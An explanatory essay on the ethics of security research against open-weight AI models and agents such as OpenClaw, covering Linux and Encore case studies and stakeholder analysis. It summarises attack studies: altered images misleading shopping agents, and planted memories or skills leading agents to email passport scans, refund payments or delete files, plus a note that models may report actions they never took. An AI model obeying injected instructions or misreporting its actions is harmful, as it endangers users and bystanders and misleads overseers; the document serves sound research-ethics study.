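# The ethics of security research on open-source AI models and agent ecosystems when no human subjects take part

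## What is studied, and why researchers attack open models

Security research on open AI models is a branch of computer security. Researchers attack AI models that anyone can download, and the software through which these models act, to find weaknesses and test defences. Much of this work needs only a computer and a copy of the model, so papers often state that the research used only public models and involved no human subjects. (A human subject is, roughly, a living person whom a researcher studies directly or through private data.) Even when accurate, this statement can leave out the people who use the software under attack, maintain it, or deal with it without knowing, and the ethics of the field is largely about these people.

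### Open-weight models

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) gives Meta's Llama series and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so someone who types a question into ChatGPT gets text back but not the parameters.

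People often call open-weight models "open-source", and Fox and colleagues use both terms for the same models. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, reserves "open source" for systems that come with all the necessary code, data and parameters under legal terms it has approved. Tse and colleagues point out that most frontier models called open-source don't meet this definition, because their developers withhold the training data and training pipeline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats openness as a spectrum, from models that a company keeps for internal use, through models that outsiders can query or adapt over the internet, to full releases of weights, code and data.

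The difference matters little for most attacks, since the attacker works on the finished model and doesn't need its training data. It matters more when a researcher wants to explain a weakness, because the cause may lie in data that nobody outside the company has seen. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but no release of weights, however partial, can be undone, because other people already have copies on their machines.

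Many of the models researchers attack are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. For example, a person can show a VLM a photograph of a shelf and ask which item is the cheapest. In a typical large VLM, an encoder turns the image into numbers, a connecting layer converts those numbers into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

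### Agents, skills and registries

A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools, so its output leads to actions such as opening a web page, running code, or sending a message. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three abilities that set agents apart from ordinary chatbots. An agent can break a task into steps and revise them (planning), keep information between sessions (memory), and use outside programs (tool use).

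OpenClaw, the subject of their paper, is a good example of the software that has developed around agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name, as a free personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. By April 2026 it had about 359,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program is open source in the ordinary software sense, but users can connect it to either the open-weight DeepSeek models or closed ones such as Claude and GPT.

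A request passes through several parts of the system. Suppose a user writes on WhatsApp, "summarise my recent conversations and make a to-do list". A component called the gateway receives the message and assigns it to a session. The agent runtime then assembles the model's input, including the request, the stored history and any relevant add-ons. The tool layer carries out the actions in the model's output, and the system stores a record of the exchange, which can affect what the agent does later. Jin and colleagues stress that untrusted material can enter or spread through each of these parts. In this example, the agent reads messages from people who may not know it exists.

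The add-ons are called skills. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, and sometimes code, that gives the agent a new ability such as managing a calendar. Users find and install skills through a registry, a public catalogue of software. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation page, anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload to it. The registry runs automated checks on uploads, users can report suspicious packages, and moderators can hide a package or ban the account behind it. In their security advice, OpenClaw's developers still tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before switching them on. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found malicious skills on ClawHub in 2026.

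The term "agent ecosystem" usually covers the agent software, the add-ons, the tool servers and registries, and the people who build, host and use them. The term is useful because a flaw in one part often affects people in another. A careless skill author can put everyone who installs the skill at risk, and those users depend on the author or the registry's moderators to remove it.

### The main kinds of attack

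Google Scholar listed about 2,670 papers on attacks against vision-language models for 2024 alone, according to the survey *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Four kinds of attack matter most for open models and agents.

An adversarial image is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it or behaves as the attacker wants. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content that its safeguards should block. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as though they came from its user. A poisoned skill is an add-on designed to work against the person who installs it.

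Adversarial images and jailbreaks work against a model on its own. Once the model has tools, prompt injection becomes serious and poisoned skills become possible. Jin and colleagues adopt a distinction from earlier work between threats to an agent and threats through it. The same altered photograph can be either. It causes a chatbot to write a wrong caption, but it may cause an agent with a credit card to buy the wrong item at someone's expense.

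### Why open models are the usual targets

Dai and colleagues list nine large vision-language models that researchers commonly attack. Seven are open to inspection. The exceptions are OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini.

The most obvious reason researchers attack open models is that they have full access to them. This allows white-box attacks, which use the model's structure and parameters, as well as black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. White-box attacks are often more effective, so they are a harder test for a defence. They are also realistic for open-weight models, because a criminal can download the same file as the researcher, whereas few real attackers have such complete knowledge of a closed model. Tse and colleagues count this realism among the benefits of open release.

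Open models also make results repeatable. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed models change while researchers are studying them. It cites a test of identifying prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can check the result. Closed products also combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and other components, so if an attack fails, an outsider cannot tell whether the model resisted it or a filter caught it. With downloaded weights, a researcher can run a fixed version of the model by itself.

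Whether a study needs a model that stays unchanged depends on its claim. One success against a closed model is enough to show that an attack is possible, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs. But a researcher who wants to show that one model resists attack better than another needs both models to stay the same. Downloading the weights helps a great deal but does not guarantee identical results, since differences in hardware and software can also alter a model's behaviour.

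Open weights also let researchers study models they could not afford to train. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The largest open models still need substantial computing power to study, so a small university laboratory will usually pick a small one. Working on a local copy also avoids burdening others, since trial and error on a closed model means sending many hostile inputs to a company's servers, where they take up capacity meant for customers.

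These reasons are good and partly ethical, but the research can still have consequences outside the laboratory. An attack built on one model sometimes works against another, which researchers call transfer, and some attackers use an open model to develop attacks on a closed one. Open models are also not necessarily far behind commercial ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models at only several months.

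### An experiment in a simulated shop

In one such study, *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Paredes La Torre built a self-contained online shop solely for the experiment and tested two shopping agents in it. Each agent controlled a web browser. When given a short order such as "buy sweater", it took a screenshot of the shop and passed it to a vision-language model, which returned the item to click and a reason for the choice. One agent used LLaVA-v1.5-7B and the other used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both are open-weight models with about seven billion parameters, and both ran on the author's own servers.

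The author then put altered product images into the shop and counted how often the agents failed to buy the right item. He compared three ways of producing the images: two standard techniques, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), and a third based on CLIP, an older open model that matches pictures with text. He ran 630 trials in each condition.

| Images in the shop | LLaVA: no correct purchase | Qwen2.5-VL: no correct purchase |
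|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| BIM | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| CLIP-based | 66.9% | 15.5% |

The author reports the failure rates for altered images as attack success rates, which somewhat overstates the attacks' effect because the agents would have made some of those mistakes anyway. After subtracting the failure rates for unaltered images, the strongest attack added about 57 percentage points to LLaVA's failure rate and about 14 to Qwen's, which is still a wide gap. The difference between BIM and PGD (1.2 points for either model) is small enough that it could be due to chance.

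Qwen2.5-VL failed much less often than LLaVA in absolute terms, but the strongest attack multiplied its failures by about nine, compared with about seven for LLaVA. Under that attack it got more than one order in seven wrong, which would make a shopping assistant hard to sell. The author suggests that differences in architecture explain Qwen's advantage. That may be right, but the models also differ in their training, and a comparison of two models cannot separate these causes. Fox and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested a larger version of LLaVA against Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about pictures. LLaVA again lost more accuracy under attack, although it had started with the higher score, and they left both architecture and training open as possible explanations.

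The paper's headline success rates do not distinguish between disrupting a purchase and steering the agent to the altered product. In one example, the user asks for a pair of trousers and the agent clicks on a golf bag, on the grounds that the bag is a pair of trousers. The altered picture was of a third product, a sweatshirt, so the attack disrupted the purchase without getting the agent to choose the altered product. In another example, the user asks for a sweater and the agent picks the altered sweatshirt, a similar garment priced at $7,400. A dishonest seller would care far more about the second outcome. The study is good evidence that altered images can disrupt a small open agent, but weaker evidence that an attacker could profit from one. It did not test the much larger open models now in circulation, some of which have a trillion parameters.

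Paredes La Torre's paper has no ethics statement, does not mention human subjects, and does not record whether he told the developers of LLaVA or Qwen what he had found. The nearest thing to a justification is a remark that the findings are relevant to security testing before commercial deployment. Nothing more probably seemed necessary, because the shop had no customers, the sellers did not exist, and the several thousand test runs ran on machines under the author's control.

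But the author modeled the shop on real ones so that the results would apply outside the experiment. The code is public. Someone who runs a shopping agent on LLaVA could use the paper to choose a sturdier model, and someone who wants to cheat that person could read the same paper. Neither took part in the experiment. Projects like this raise the questions of what they owe to people who take no part in them and whether they leave the world safer.

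## Who is affected when no one takes part

When American researchers report that a study involved no human subjects, they are using a legal term from the Common Rule, the regulations that US federal departments share for research on people. A study that falls outside these regulations can still harm someone.

### The legal definition

Section 46.102 of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations, *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student) conducting research" does one of two things. The investigator may obtain information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and then use, study or analyse them. Or the investigator may obtain, use, study, analyse or generate private information or biological samples that identify the person.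 The Social Security Administration's version has the same wording.

Some of these terms are broader than they sound. Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject, even an email. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research, as well as physical procedures such as drawing blood. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, or if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

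Paredes La Torre's experiment with a simulated shop was research, which HHS defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, but he could correctly have stated that it involved no human subjects. The two shopping agents were not living individuals. He sent screenshots to programs on his own servers, so he communicated with nobody, and he changed nobody's environment because the shop had no customers. Nothing in his account suggests that the product pictures contained private information about anyone.

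Small changes to such a study can introduce human subjects. If the author had asked volunteers whether they could see the alterations in his images, they would have been human subjects, because he would have collected information about their perception by interacting with them. A researcher who gets a downloaded model to repeat a stranger's home address from its training data has obtained information about a living person, and whether it counts as private depends on where the address came from. The source matters for test images too, since a hospital scan is private in a way that a stock photograph isn't. So using only public models does not by itself establish that a study has no human subjects, although both are true of most attack studies.

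### What the ethics board doesn't weigh

Ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, review research on human subjects before it starts. The full US regulations, in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), apply to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Universities generally require review of other human-subjects research too, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, but researchers in other countries may have no such board. An independent researcher without federal funding may never deal with one.

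Even when a board reviews a security study, it may overlook the main danger, which is misuse of the findings. To approve research, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the knowledge gained. HHS tells boards not to count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks. Its example is an effect on public policy, and the instruction presumably exists so that boards don't block studies because they dislike where the results might lead. But a criminal's use of a published attack also looks like an effect of applying knowledge, so a board that followed the instruction could approve an attack study without considering misuse.

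The regulations mention people other than subjects in one place, where they require institutions to promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". This requirement applies only after something has gone wrong, and only in studies that were already under review.

### The Menlo Report

Computer scientists had noticed this gap well before agents existed. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) set out ethical principles for research on information and communication technology in *The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. The group started from the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis for the Common Rule, and asked what had to change once researchers could reach people through machines.

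They point out that a doctor meets the patient, while a security researcher usually deals with a computer and may not know who depends on it. Networks also operate at a greater scale and speed than medical trials, so a mistake can affect a great many people before anyone notices. A list of participants is therefore a poor guide to who might get hurt. They read the Common Rule as an attempt to protect people whom research might harm, and think the link between "human" and "research subject" has obscured that purpose. They propose asking whether an activity has "human-harming potential" instead of whether it involves human subjects. Their examples include malware on hijacked computers, medical devices inside the body, and avatars in online virtual worlds, and a careless experiment on any of these could injure someone.

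*The Menlo Report* has four principles, of which the first three come from Belmont:

- **Respect for persons.** Taking part in research should be voluntary and rest on informed consent. Researchers should also respect people who are not the targets of a study but whom it affects.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should avoid doing harm, assess risks and benefits systematically, and try to increase the benefits and reduce the harms.
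- **Justice.** Researchers should choose subjects fairly and spread burdens and benefits fairly. They should not pick on a group merely because it is convenient.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

For open models, the principles cover a lot that the legal definition leaves out. Someone who runs a shopping agent at home did not consent to the publication of an attack on it, and under the first principle their interests count even though no researcher knows of them. Under the third, it matters that a hobbyist who wrote a calendar skill, unlike Meta, has no security team.

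Nearly all software research could harm somebody. *The Menlo Report* recommends comparing a study's risks with those people already face in ordinary computer use, and judging the researcher by the standard of a reasonable colleague, rather than requiring researchers to eliminate every risk. In one example, a researcher runs live malware to watch how criminals control it, and the malware might escape despite several layers of protection. The reviewers should compare that risk with the infections and crashes that users already face, and weigh it against the value of understanding the malware. This approach is sensible, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement, especially in a new field where nobody has settled what a reasonable researcher does.

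The report is also not binding in itself. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that security conferences often refer authors to it, but that the Department of Homeland Security has marked it as archived without offering a replacement. Two later studies, neither about AI, show how an ethics board and a research community can reach different conclusions about the same experiment.

### Flawed patches for Linux

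The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Programmers propose changes to it, called patches, and maintainers review them by email before accepting them. In August 2020 Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, and his group tested whether a contributor could get a security flaw past this review. The group sent maintainers what it called "hypocrite commits", patches that looked like small repairs but would have introduced flaws. The maintainers did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers say they pointed out each flaw before anyone merged the code.

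The group did not consult the university's ethics board before the experiment. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that the researchers did not realise they were enrolling people without consent. The researchers approached the board only after the experiment was over, when they were advised to during peer review. The board decided that the experiment was not human-subjects research, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, accepted the paper.

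The researchers put their findings on GitHub on 10 February 2021, but they drew little attention for several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned UMN Researchers Apologize to Linux Community*. The dispute was set off by a different Minnesota project, which was supposed to identify bugs introduced by other people's patches. In April, that project angered Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The kernel community then banned the whole university from contributing.

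The heads of the computer science department responded on 21 April. The mailing-list thread in Silas (2021), *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, contains their full statement. They wrote that they had learned the details of the research that day and suspended it immediately, and they promised to investigate both the method and "the process by which this research method was approved". A few days later Lu and two graduate students, Qiushi Wu and Aditya Pakki, apologised to the Linux community. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board had meanwhile sent the university a list of demands to meet before the university could seek forgiveness.

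The researchers withdrew the paper after the conference had accepted it, so the conference never published it. Conferences later set up committees to examine papers that raise ethical concerns. The disagreement continued at Minnesota, much of it about the role of ethics boards. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* quotes Professor Oakes, an epidemiologist at the university, who said Lu had received counselling on the mistakes in his approach. Oakes was also frustrated with the Linux leaders and their conditions for trusting the university again.

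Whether the board was right depends on the words "about whom" in the definition. The researchers communicated with living people, which counts as interaction, and learned whether those people would accept a bad patch. A study of whether reviewers catch mistakes is surely at least partly about the reviewers, though one could argue in the board's favour that the information was about how an open-source project reviews code, not about any individual. If the maintainers had been subjects, the deception would have mattered too, because HHS exempts some brief and harmless behavioural experiments from the policy, but not those that deceive subjects who have not agreed in advance to be misled. The group would probably have needed either the maintainers' consent or a board's permission to do without it.

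The harm to people does not depend on this legal question. Maintainers spent time reviewing patches that the researchers never meant them to accept, and they lost confidence in contributors from the University of Minnesota. Programmers at the university who were uninvolved in the study could no longer contribute either. If the researchers' warnings had failed, the flaws in the patches could have reached people who run Linux.

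The best defence of the study is that real attackers don't announce themselves, and that a reviewer who expects a trick will read more carefully. This is a good reason not to warn each reviewer on the day, but the researchers could still have asked permission from a few senior people in the project, who would have kept the secret and made sure that no flawed patch got through. Companies test their staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way. Or the researchers could have invited maintainers to sign up for a test at some point in the following year. Either plan would have made the test less realistic, and the kernel's leaders might have refused, but then the researchers would have known that they did not have consent.

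### Censorship tests in strangers' browsers

The researchers in the Linux case at least wrote to the people they were testing, whereas those in Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster's 2015 Encore study dealt only with browsers. Encore measured internet censorship using a short piece of code that owners of ordinary websites added to their pages. When someone visited one of these pages, their browser would, without their knowledge, try to load something from a site that a government might block and report whether it had succeeded.

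The measurements were useful because they came from real connections in many countries, but that also meant they could put people at risk. A government that monitors the internet might see that a particular household had tried to reach a banned site. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues say the study became controversial because of these risks to users under repressive governments. Burnett and Feamster replied that ordinary web pages already cause browsers to contact other sites, for example to display a "share" button. The Menlo group recommends this kind of comparison with everyday risk. The argument is fairly good for tests that contact Facebook or YouTube, but much weaker for tests that contact a banned opposition site, which no ordinary page would load.

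Like the Linux researchers, Burnett and Feamster went to their ethics boards, at Georgia Tech and Princeton. Both boards declined to review the study, saying that it collected no personally identifying information and was not human-subjects research. The networking conference SIGCOMM accepted the paper but printed a statement above it from the programme committee. The committee wrote that it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments, and that it would have rejected the paper without review if Burnett and Feamster had not consulted their boards. So the committee relied on the boards for an ethical check, but the boards had decided only that the study was outside their remit.

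The boards may well have read the definition correctly. Visitors were in danger because their own computers made requests that a government could log, whether or not the researchers recorded names. Not collecting personal data protects people from leaks of the researchers' records, but it didn't reduce this risk. Hantke and colleagues mention a 2020 paper by Macnish and van der Ham that uses Encore to illustrate another problem, the lack of technical expertise on ethics boards. A board member who doesn't know how a browser loads a page would have trouble seeing that anyone was at risk.

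An experiment with agents could easily repeat the pattern. If a researcher plants a harmless instruction on a public web page to see how many agents follow it, strangers' computers will do things their owners did not ask for, and the researcher may never learn who the owners are.

### The people around an open model

Researchers can use *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) to identify whom a study might affect. The guide defines a stakeholder as any person, group or institution that can influence a system or the work done on it, or that feels the effects, and it lists thirteen types. Direct stakeholders interact with the research or have an explicit part in it, while indirect stakeholders feel only its consequences. The table applies eight of the types to open models and agents.

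| People | Type in the guide | How a study might affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Software maintainers | They have to deal with a flaw in a model that others have already copied |
| Model hosts and skill registries | System operators | Test uploads and bulk downloads use their capacity and their moderators' time |
| Skill authors | Software maintainers | A paper may describe their work as unsafe or malicious |
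| People in training or test images | Data subjects | Their faces may appear in the paper or in the released data |
| The researchers | Research team | They may see disturbing output or face legal trouble |
| Companies that build on the model | Private institutions | Their products may share its weakness |
| People who use agents | End users | Attackers may copy the method, or the users may get a safer product |
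| People who deal with someone else's agent | Broader public | The agent may leak their messages or act on false information about them |
| Attackers | Adversaries | They may gain a working technique |

Stakeholders are classed as direct or indirect by how closely they are connected to the research, not by how much it could harm them. A registry's moderators are direct stakeholders in a study that uploads a test skill, but they may lose only an hour. A user who has never heard of the study could lose money if a criminal copies the attack.

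Whether a group is a direct or indirect stakeholder can also depend on the project. Davis and colleagues list adversaries as indirect stakeholders in their general table, but as direct ones in a worked example about EmNetTest, a tool for finding flaws in the networking software of small devices, because attackers could run the tool themselves. The EmNetTest researchers studied 61 known vulnerabilities and tested existing software, with no human participants. Davis and colleagues still identify six groups with something at stake, from the software's maintainers to people who own the devices. A study that releases a program for making adversarial images would have a similar list of stakeholders.

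Developers and downstream users are harder to separate for AI models than for most products, because developers build models out of other models. LLaVA-v1.5, one of the two models in the simulated shop, uses an image encoder from CLIP. A weakness in that encoder concerns CLIP's developers, LLaVA's developers, and anyone who has built a product on LLaVA. People in the last group may not know that their product contains CLIP. A researcher who contacts only the developer named in the paper's title may miss most of the people who need to act.

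Bystanders are the easiest to overlook. If an attack gets an OpenClaw agent to forward its user's WhatsApp conversations to a stranger, the friends who wrote the messages lose their privacy along with the user. Those friends never chose to use an agent, and they can't protect themselves by reading security advice or picking a better model.

People whose photographs are used in research can also be affected. Suppose a researcher takes a photograph of a real person from a public dataset, alters it so that a vision-language model describes the person as a wanted criminal, and publishes the picture with the model's answer. The figure puts the person's face next to an accusation in a paper that will stay online for years. A picture of a fruit bowl would usually demonstrate the same weakness. If the attack only works on faces, the researcher can use volunteers, who would have to agree to publication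 and might count as human subjects.

Researchers also bear risks. Somebody often has to read a model's output to find out whether a jailbreak works, and that output may describe torture or child abuse. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, quote guidance in which the USENIX Security conference lists exposure to psychologically disturbing content among the tangible harms of research and tells authors to consider the well-being of the research team. In a university laboratory the reading may fall to a student, who can find it hard to refuse a supervisor. The supervisor can ask for volunteers, let people stop without giving a reason, and use a program to filter out the worst material first. Researchers may also face legal or professional trouble, as Davis and colleagues point out, and a junior author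 usually has less protection from it than a professor.

### Collecting skills by named authors

Many studies of agents collect skills from a registry and search them for unsafe code or malicious instructions. The skills are public, but people wrote them, often under their own names.

Downloading and analysing the files usually isn't human-subjects research, because the researcher does not interact with the authors and a package published for others to install is not private information. HHS also exempts secondary research on identifiable private information when that information is publicly available. The Menlo group advises some caution, because boards interpret "public" data differently and may not apply the exemption to everything that is open to view. Emailing authors to ask why they wrote the code as they did is different, because that is an interview. It may still qualify for an exemption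 if nobody can identify the authors from the records, or if disclosing their answers could not reasonably damage them.

Publishing the results poses the greater risk to authors. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 harmless skills and a researcher's scanner wrongly flags 1% of them. Publishing those as "malicious skills" would falsely accuse 100 honest authors, some of whom may have listed the skill on a job application. An author who wrote bad code through carelessness could also fairly complain if the researcher grouped them with thieves. The researcher can check every flagged package by hand, separate careless code from hostile code, write to authors before naming them, and publish totals instead of names where the names add nothing.

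If a skill is stealing passwords, users need to know its name, and their interest in a quick warning outweighs its author's interest in a good reputation. The researcher should have strong evidence before naming anyone, but need not be certain while people are still installing the skill.

Public files can also contain private information. A careless author may leave an access key or a customer's email address in a skill. The author published the file but clearly did not intend to publish the key, and the customer had no say. Researchers may need to note that the key is there, but logging in with it to test it means entering someone's account without permission, which would bring private information into the study and might be a crime.

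### Posting where the accounts belong to agents

Some online platforms are meant for AI agents. On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, agents post and reply to one another while their owners look on. A researcher could run an experiment there in which every account belongs to a program. The researcher might post a harmless hidden instruction, such as a request to include a certain word in the reply, and count how many agents comply.

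It is unclear whether this case involves human subjects under the Common Rule. An agent isn't a living individual, and a tally of how many agents used the word is information about software. But the agent may run on its owner's computer, with access to the owner's files and email. HHS counts manipulation of a person's environment as intervention, and *The Menlo Report* suggests that this could include manipulating people's computing devices or automated home appliances. The definition would apply only if the researcher also obtained information about the owner, but this could happen by accident, since an agent's reply might include its owner's name, employer or plans. People may also be typing the replies from some accounts.

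The ethical side is clearer, because the experiment uses other people's property and the owners pay for the computing. The researcher doesn't know what tools each agent has, so a request that is harmless for one could be harmful for another. The avatars in the Menlo group's examples are a close parallel, since harm to an avatar matters because of the person behind it. As in the Linux experiment, the researcher sends a deceptive message to see whether it gets through, and doesn't ask the people who would have to clean up afterwards.

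Reading public posts on such a platform is much easier to justify, provided the researcher removes details about owners. For anything that involves posting, the researcher could invite owners to enrol their agents, or run a private copy of the platform. The platform's operator could also give permission. The Menlo group accepts that a provider may sometimes consent on behalf of its customers when it isn't feasible to ask each of them. But this depends on what the customers have agreed to, and an operator's approval does little to justify an experiment that could access people's email.

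### Whether a model could be a subject

The Common Rule protects only living individuals, so it excludes AI models whether or not they have experiences. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies should begin to assess their systems for signs of this. If a future model is conscious or robustly agentic, sending it thousands of abusive messages to test its safeguards might wrong it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objected in a 2025 essay that there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems, and that encouraging people to believe in it would create false attachments and distract from the welfare of humans and animals. Nobody has a reliable test that could settle the dispute, partly because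 a model trained on human writing can describe suffering fluently whether or not it feels anything. The case for treating the small open models in most attack studies as subjects is very weak, while the people who use them can certainly be harmed. A researcher who is unsure can avoid running more hostile tests than the study needs, which also saves computing time.

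## Choosing where to run the experiment

The same attack can endanger nobody or many people, depending on where a researcher runs it. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to send away its user's files. Testing it on a downloaded model with no internet connection only produces text, but publishing it in a skill on a public registry can expose strangers' real files. Most studies of open models and agents use one of five settings, which the table lists in order of how much they can affect other people.

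| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show | Whom it could harm | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model, offline | Whether the attack works on the model itself | Whether a product built on the model would act on the bad output | The research team and people in the test data | The model's licence |
| Simulated environment | What an agent does after the attack | How real services would respond | The same people, and outsiders if the agent can reach the internet | Software licences, and the provider's terms if a company hosts the model |
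| Own installation with test accounts | Whether harmful actions go through on real services | How often other people would fall for the attack | Service providers, and anyone whose real data is on the machine | The terms of every connected service |
| Measurement of a public registry | How common a flaw or a malicious skill is | How many people it has hurt | Skill authors, and people whose details have leaked into the files | The registry's terms, and sometimes an ethics board |
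| Test on a live registry or service | How real users and operators react | What a damaging attack would do, unless someone suffers the damage | Users, operators and bystanders | Consent from the operator and from the users |

A researcher should usually pick the setting with the least reach that can still answer the question. USENIX, in its guidelines for 2026, tells security researchers who test live services to consider other methods, even if they are more difficult, and to scale their experiments down. It adds that a similar past experiment doesn't automatically justify a new one.

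### Offline models and simulations

An offline test can hurt outsiders only through its data or its publication, so it is a natural place to develop an attack, even if the researcher plans to test it elsewhere later. However, the results apply only to the model. If an altered photograph makes a model name the wrong product, a real shopping service might still ask the customer to confirm the order or refuse the payment.

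A simulation imitates the missing parts, which is how the simulated-shop study could count failed purchases instead of wrong captions. But the researcher also writes the rules of the imitation, and mistakes in those rules can make an attack look more or less harmful than it is. A simulated payment service will refund a thousand customers if the researcher forgot to add a limit, whereas a real one might block the account after ten. Conversely, an attack that plants a false memory on Monday and uses it on Thursday will look harmless in a simulation that starts afresh every time.

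### A real agent with test accounts

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, wanted to avoid these errors without putting outsiders at risk. They set up their own copy of OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and gave it access to the machine's files and to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, using only accounts they controlled. Stripe ran in test mode, so no real money moved, and all emails went to the team's own addresses. The agent worked in a test folder, which the team's software backed up and restored.

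The team planted harmful material in the agent's memory, its skills, or the files that define how it behaves and whom it trusts. They then made a request that could set off the harm, usually in a later session. The 12 scenarios included emailing the owner's passport scan to an attacker, refunding all recent payments, and deleting the agent's own workspace. They ran 88 test cases five times on each of four models, for a total of 1,760 runs.

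An attack counted as successful if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. This happened in 24.6% of cases on average when the team planted nothing. The figure rose to 64.3% when the team altered the agent's behaviour and trust files, 68.3% when they installed a bad skill, and 74.4% when they planted a false memory.

Because the services were real, the team could check whether an email had arrived or whether Stripe had recorded a refund. These checks are better evidence than the agent's own account, since a model can write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

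The 24.6% is also a reason to give control runs in similar studies the same protection as attack runs. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious of the four models, took the harmful action in 10% of cases with nothing planted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 36.7%. If the researchers had connected a real inbox and customer list, they could have leaked private data or lost money before attacking anything.

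The experiment provides less evidence about how attackers get in. For skills, the team counted installation as a successful first step, so that step always succeeded by definition. That is reasonable in a study of what a bad skill does once installed, but it doesn't show how many people would install one. The team also tested one agent program in scenarios they wrote by hand, so the percentages are not estimates of how often attacks succeed against the public.

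Although the team owned the installation, all four models were closed, so every run sent prompts to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and some of those prompts were hostile. At this scale the cost to the companies was probably trivial. The team's ethics statement covers the accounts, payments, recipients and files, but not the terms on which these companies offer their models. Running an open-weight model on the team's own hardware would have avoided this problem, but the results would have been about a different model.

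### Measuring a public registry

A researcher can measure how common malicious skills are by downloading and inspecting them, without installing anything on a stranger's computer. The security company Koi did this with all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its report, *ClawHavoc*, identifies 341 of them as malicious, or about 12%, and traces 335 of those to what appeared to be a single campaign.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, studied a much larger set of 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They found that automatic scanners gave very different results. One scanner on ClawHub flagged 41.93% of the skills it checked, while one on the marketplace Skills.sh flagged 3.79%. Of the 27,111 skills checked by the same five scanners, only 33 were flagged by all five.

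A check of the software projects containing 2,887 flagged skills found that only 0.52% of the skills, about 15, belonged to a project that also looked malicious. The risk of accusing honest authors is therefore real.

The 0.52% figure is weaker evidence that skills are safe. The team had to exclude ClawHub from this step because it hosts skills without a surrounding project, so the result doesn't contradict Koi's 12%. A language model judged each project from a few hundred lines at most. If an attacker wrote a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill, this method would probably count the skill as harmless.

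Reading public files is the least intrusive way to study real skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues went further. Their software searched the skills for leaked passwords and access keys, then tried them on the services they belonged to, and twelve worked. Trying the keys gave a more accurate count, since many strings that look like keys no longer work or were never real, but the gain doesn't seem worth the intrusion. The researchers could have counted likely keys, warned each owner, and let them check.

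Their other intervention is easier to defend. Some skills pointed to GitHub projects whose owners had changed their account names, so an attacker could have registered the old name and sent a hostile skill to everyone who used the link. The team found 121 such skills, pointing to seven projects. They registered the old names to keep attackers from taking them, and told the affected platforms. This interfered with a live service, but it protected users and the team can undo it. A careful plan would also include when the team will give up the names and to whom.

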